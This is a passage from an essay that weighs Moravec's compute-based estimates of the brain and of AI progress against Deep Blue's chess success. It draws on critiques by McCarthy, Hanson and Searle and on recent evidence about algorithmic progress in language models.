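Before the match, Moravec had used a much smaller fraction. In 1996 the IBM researcher Zadrozny, in *Natural Language Processing*, summarised Moravec's earlier figures as 10,000 MIPS for grandmaster chess and 10 million for the brain, a ratio of 1/1,000. A world champion is stronger than a typical grandmaster, so the two fractions don't strictly conflict. But by 1998 the chess figure had risen by a factor of 300 and the brain figure by a factor of 10, and Moravec treated the new ratio as support for his new estimate of the brain.

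If a machine had needed more than 100 million MIPS to match Kasparov, the result would have counted against Moravec's estimate, since no brain can work at more than 100% efficiency. The test could therefore show that an estimate was too low, but not that it was too high. Taken at face value, Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS rules out Moravec's 1970s figure of 1 million. It is compatible with Sandberg's 10 billion MIPS if Kasparov's brain was about 1/3,000 efficient at chess, and with the top of Carlsmith's range if it was about 1/30,000 efficient.

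Even the lower limit holds only if no smaller machine could play as well, because Moravec's definition uses the smallest sufficient computer. Deep Blue showed only that 3 million MIPS was enough. *Measuring hardware overhang* puts Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level on 68 MIPS, which would make Kasparov's efficiency at most about one in 1.5 million. If the 68 MIPS projection were a thousand times too low, his efficiency would still be only about one in 1,500. If 68 MIPS is enough for world-championship chess, Kasparov's play doesn't require a brain more powerful than that, so the match can't rule out any serious estimate of the brain's computing power.

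Moravec's other figures also show how much efficiency can vary between tasks. He rated human beings at less than a millionth of a MIPS for general-purpose calculation. For a brain capable of 100 million MIPS, that is an efficiency below one in 100 trillion, while the retina's efficiency at its own job is 1 by definition. In *The Universal Robot*, he recalled that early reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. This is good evidence that people reason much less efficiently than they see, but it doesn't show where chess falls between vision and arithmetic.

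The method gives odd results for players just below Kasparov. Deep Blue Jr., a version with 24 chips, searched 20 to 30 million positions a second, or about 400,000 MIPS at Moravec's rate. Hsu rated it above 2700, among the ten best players in the world, based on its results against the project's own grandmasters. A human of that strength would be using his brain at about 1/250 efficiency. Kasparov, rated roughly 100 points higher, would be using his eight times as efficiently. Moravec seems to have accepted something like this, since he wrote that hardly anyone but Kasparov could reach 1/30. A simpler explanation is that machines at this level need much more search to gain a few rating points, which is little evidence of how grandmasters' brains differ.

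Moravec could reply that his 100 million MIPS was an estimate for one kind of program, not a minimum for all programs. In his essay *ripples and puddles*, he explained that the figure assumes programs that imitate the brain in units of a few hundred neurons, about the scale of an edge detector in the retina. He allowed that more abstract programs might need much less computing power and might even run on existing computers, though devising them could take geniuses lifetimes. This is a reasonable defence of the estimate, but it means that chess can't be used to check it. Deep Blue and Stockfish are abstract programs that don't imitate the brain in this way, so we can't use the power they need to estimate how much a brain-imitating program would require.

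## Whether success at chess says anything about intelligence in general

### One fast field among many slow ones

Chess may still support Moravec's claim that computing power sets the pace of AI, even if it can't be used to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. In *The big freeze*, Moravec (1998) charted how AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS for three decades, after which their computing power doubled yearly to several hundred MIPS by 1998. Chess machines appear as a row of knights rising far above the line for these programs. In a 2000 version, *AI's Sudden Boil*, the positions of the highest knights depend on the same conversion as the figure of 3 million MIPS for Deep Blue.

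The chart compares one well-equipped field with many poorly equipped ones. Moravec also named oil exploration and intelligence gathering as exceptions, but much of that work was secret, so chess was the main case outsiders could follow. Chess also has exact rules and undisputed results, and a programmer can test any change by playing more games, so it might have pulled ahead even on the same computers as other fields.

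Moravec's history includes two programs that IBM had running on the IBM 704 in 1958, Bernstein's chess program and Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Bernstein's program played very badly, while Samuel's learned how to score positions and beat a Connecticut champion. Checkers is the simpler game, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of programming skill, but it does show that results can differ widely on the same hardware.

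A better comparison looks at the same field before and after its computers got faster. Moravec reported that good programs for reading printed text appeared as ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and that programs able to learn unusual typefaces followed once computers passed 100 MIPS. But the methods changed too, as the newer programs learned from examples. Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recogniser, trained on hundreds of hours of recordings. Faster computers made that kind of learning practical, but it also required people to collect the recordings.

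Moravec gives a similar example from mathematics. In 1996 the theorem prover EQP proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, after running for five weeks at 50 MIPS. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years. That is slow but possible, so faster hardware probably helped most by letting researchers find out in reasonable time which searches were worth running.

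### Knowledge and structure

Hanson suspected that Moravec's pattern resulted from how researchers chose their problems. Progress in chess, image analysis and speech recognition had kept pace with hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they expected processing speed to hold them back. They had instead chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. If they were right, faster computers would help with chess but do little for common sense, and progress in chess would not be evidence about the rest of AI.

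Moravec replied that the pioneers of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to capture only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether hardware also determined how quickly that knowledge could be acquired. Moravec didn't answer directly, but his 1998 reply conceded much of Hanson's point. He expected bigger AI systems to need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet mustered, and hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

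Later events were more favorable to Moravec's view. In the 1980s the Cyc project began writing down common sense by hand, which its researchers expected to take over 100 million logical sentences. Language models now learn much of this knowledge by training on text, which takes enormous computing power. So machines had lacked this knowledge partly because they lacked computing power, though the models also needed a vast supply of digital text written for other purposes.

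Duch mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation programme of the 1980s, which emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, and said that "not much came out of it". He thought machines needed structure as well as speed. That structure is fairly simple in chess, more complex in Go and more complex still in everyday thinking.

Moravec answered by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than ours, while he put the gap between AI's computers and the human brain at a factor of a hundred million. This is a good argument that scale is necessary, which Duch had already granted, but it doesn't show that scale is enough. Elephants don't have human intelligence, even though their brains are about three times as large as ours.

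### Where brute force works

In his 1976 *Comments*, McCarthy objected that speed helps only if you have a method that would work if it ran fast enough. He called it "simply false" that such brute-force methods were known for most AI problems. If the ideas of the time were inadequate, he argued, even a billion times the computing power might not produce human-level intelligence. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted.

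McCarthy also suggested a way to test whether vision programs lacked only speed. If they did, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate one that worked properly but very slowly. By Moravec's estimates, an ordinary laboratory computer could fully process a million-point picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and the newer KL-10 could do it in nine hours.

This is a fair challenge to the strongest version of the compute thesis, though later work in robot vision partly answered it. By 1998 Moravec could cite programs that found objects in a cluttered bin in about an hour at 10 MIPS. The same work would take under four seconds at 10,000 MIPS. The challenge is less fair to his claim about the pace of progress. A researcher who waits nine hours for each picture can't try many programs, and Moravec expected most progress to come from trying many.

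Chess would easily pass McCarthy's test, because minimax plays perfectly if it has unlimited time. Minimax can do this only because a program can generate every legal move and recognise a win when it reaches one. Mathematical proof is similar, since a computer can check each step, but there are far more possible steps. A robot cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen has no complete list of its options and no exact way to predict the result of each, so more speed doesn't by itself give it anything to search.

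Deep Blue's method was a special case even among board games. In *AI as Sport*, published a month after the rematch, McCarthy (1997) recalled the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. McCarthy complained that chess programmers had behaved like geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing and produced very fast flies but only some science.

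McCarthy listed three human methods that chess programs did without. People consider only a few promising moves, reject a move if a similar one failed in a similar position, and divide the board into regions, which they analyse somewhat separately before considering how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but the programs of the time couldn't search it deeply. He considered Go, with up to 361 moves in a position, hopeless for programs that didn't divide the board.

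McCarthy also wrote that champion-level chess was possible with far less computation than Deep Blue used, and he proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing. The projection that Stockfish 8 would match Kasparov on 68 MIPS supports his claim. His forecast for Go was less accurate. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to pick out promising moves, and its designers did not have to program a way of dividing the board. McCarthy was right that Go needed more than Deep Blue's kind of search, but training AlphaGo took a great deal of computing power.

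This history makes chess better evidence about methods than Deep Blue alone would suggest. The same basic program, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Kasparov later wrote that chess still had a role as a laboratory of cognition. But all three games are board games with exact rules, so AlphaZero still had advantages that a robot in a kitchen lacks.

McCarthy and Moravec also disagreed about which player had used more computation. McCarthy thought that Deep Blue needed "many millions of times as much computing" as a human player. By Moravec's estimates, Kasparov's brain had thirty times the power of Deep Blue. They were counting different things. An article in the Washington Examiner said Kasparov could examine at most three positions a second and Deep Blue 200 million, a ratio of about 67 million. Moravec counted everything the brain's neurons could be doing, including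 whatever unconscious work lets a person compete while examining so few positions. If that work is substantial, the small number of positions doesn't show that human chess takes little computation.

### The landscape of human competence

Moravec did not think chess was typical of intelligence. He called it a "paper-thin slice of mentality", and argued in *The Universal Robot* that people seem good at reasoning only because, until recently, they had no competition. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is not well organised for it.

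In 1991 Moravec estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but the best available machine for finding and moving the pieces was complex and unreliable. The observation that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox.

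His 1998 paper presents the idea as a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. Growing computer power is a flood that began to cover the lowlands around 1950, had reached the foothills by the 1990s, and at that rate would cover the peaks within another half century.

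Deep Blue's victory fits this picture, but it can't show how high the peaks are, which Moravec had to estimate from the retina. The picture also assumes that the same flood will reach every peak, which Hanson, Duch and McCarthy doubted. Deep Blue is also an awkward example because most of its power could only be used to play chess, whereas Moravec's forecast depended on general-purpose computers becoming more powerful than Deep Blue's specialised chips.

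In *ripples and puddles* (2000), Moravec described computers as "shallow bowls", with a few exceptions, such as Deep Blue, that he called "isolated soundings". He doubted that reasoning programs would ever acquire comprehensive common sense, and expected robots that learned to perceive and move to acquire it first. He therefore used chess as evidence of what computing power could do, but did not expect chess programs themselves to develop into general intelligence.

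In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997) distinguished formal intelligence, which works in self-contained domains such as chess, from common sense, which is needed when nobody can list the options or say in advance what is relevant. His main example of common sense was conversation. He thought that Deep Blue had real formal intelligence but no common sense, and that machines with common sense might take centuries to develop.

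### Performance and understanding

Another objection is that Deep Blue understood nothing, so its success did not show intelligence. According to Moravec, its builders did not claim that it was intelligent. Van Gelder noted that IBM had a commercial reason to play down the machine's abilities, since a company that had humiliated mankind might look like Dr Frankenstein.

Moravec gave more weight to Kasparov, who found other chess computers mechanical and predictable but saw an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue. Moravec argued that engineers who know a machine from the inside will be the last to admit that it has a mind, just as a brain doesn't look intelligent under a microscope.

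Kasparov's impressions were not reliable, however. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described being stunned when Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in their first match. He later learned that it had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later. Another puzzling move unsettled him in the rematch, but according to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, eventually revealed that it was a glitch. If a glitch can look like ingenuity, a player's impression that a machine is intelligent is poor evidence that it is.

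The computer scientist Drew McDermott agreed with critics who doubted Deep Blue's intelligence, but he objected to its narrowness rather than its "blind" search. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, like those carried out by the brain's neurons. He suggested that grandmasters may work partly by comparing a position with 10,000 they have studied, which would look just as laborious if a computer did it openly. He considered Deep Blue narrow because it couldn't pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

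This objection is more useful than the philosopher John Searle's because someone could answer it by building a better machine, whereas Searle's would apply to any computer program, however capable. Reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books in 1999, Searle imagined a man who doesn't know chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols that, unknown to him, stand for chess positions. He looks up what to do and passes other symbols back. With a good enough rule book he wins, yet he understands nothing about chess. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since the man has done everything a computer does.

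Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil*, replied that understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols in the notes kept by the man in Searle's thought experiment, not in the man's head, where Searle was looking for it. Moravec estimated that a man working by hand would need about 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. At one instruction a second, he would need about 17 million years to choose one three-minute chess move, based on Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. The man would be a tiny part of that system, and we have little reason to trust our intuitions about the whole.

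Kurzweil made the same reply about the whole system. In the exchange that followed in The New York Review of Books, Searle answered that size makes no difference, because if the man can't get from the symbols to what they mean, neither can the system, even with billions of steps.

Readers can judge the compute thesis without settling this dispute. Searle granted, for the sake of argument, everything Kurzweil predicted about what faster computers would do, and denied only that their success would show consciousness or understanding. Moravec's claim about pace concerns how well machines perform, so it is compatible with Searle's view. Moravec also treated good performance as evidence of a mind, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on that.

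### What later AI adds

Computers have advanced in chess and theorem proving much as Moravec expected. Programs far outplay every human chess champion and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. His forecasts for robots were less accurate. In 1991 he expected universal robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals to arrive between 2000 and 2010, and thought they would need about 1,000 MIPS. According to his own chart, AI computers reached that level in 2000. That year he raised the requirement to 10,000 MIPS, but the computer that ran Deep Junior in 2003 exceeded this too. Robot vacuum cleaners, which he had expected to come first, did reach homes, but universal robots had not arrived by 2010.

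Moravec could say that he underestimated the computing power required. That may be true, but if he can raise the estimate whenever an expected robot fails to appear, no such failure can count against his thesis. The simpler explanation is that robots also lacked something else, such as reliable hands or enough experience of the physical world to learn from.

Language models departed from the order in which Moravec expected machines to acquire the hardest human abilities. By the early 2020s they could hold convincing conversations, while robots still struggled with ordinary housework. Text conversation is only part of social interaction, which Moravec placed among the last abilities machines would acquire, but it was van Gelder's chief example of common sense. Machines could do it about 25 years after van Gelder suggested that common sense might take centuries. McDermott's complaint about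 narrowness also doesn't apply to language models, since one model can discuss a chess game, write software and answer questions about science.

These models are therefore a better test than Deep Blue of whether computing power drives intelligence in general. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that training compute and the length of tasks AI can complete both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. This pattern resembles Moravec's chess chart and has the same weakness, because algorithms also improved over those years.

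Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* statistically separates the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power. It finds that each year developers need only about a sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability. Chess programs gained efficiency more slowly, improving 100 to 1,000 times between 2006 and Stockfish 8 in 2016, or about 1.6 to 2 times a year.

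Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives algorithms even more credit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (2026), which reported this, noted that Anthropic had not published how much each new algorithm contributed. Taken alone, these statements count against Moravec, but Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

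Both can be true, because some algorithms help little without large computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments on the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. In training runs of about 10^15 operations, using it instead of an older design, the LSTM, was equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute. At 10^17 operations the gain was 28-fold, and the researchers extrapolated a gain of about 91-fold at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer. The benefit of alpha-beta pruning also grows with computing power.

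Researchers also need computers to find better algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power available for experiments. Hanson asked Moravec for this kind of formula in 1998. The formula makes people and computers about equally important. If it applied to Moravec's thousand researchers, dismissing seven-eighths of them and spending the savings on computers would cut the rate of progress to about 42% of its previous level.

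The exponents are assumptions, and other evidence suggests that research may depend less on computing power. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the language models LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation used to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the computation used doubled every year. Barnett still found that limits on computing power alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That would be surprising if computing power were still the main bottleneck, as Moravec believed it was in 1998.
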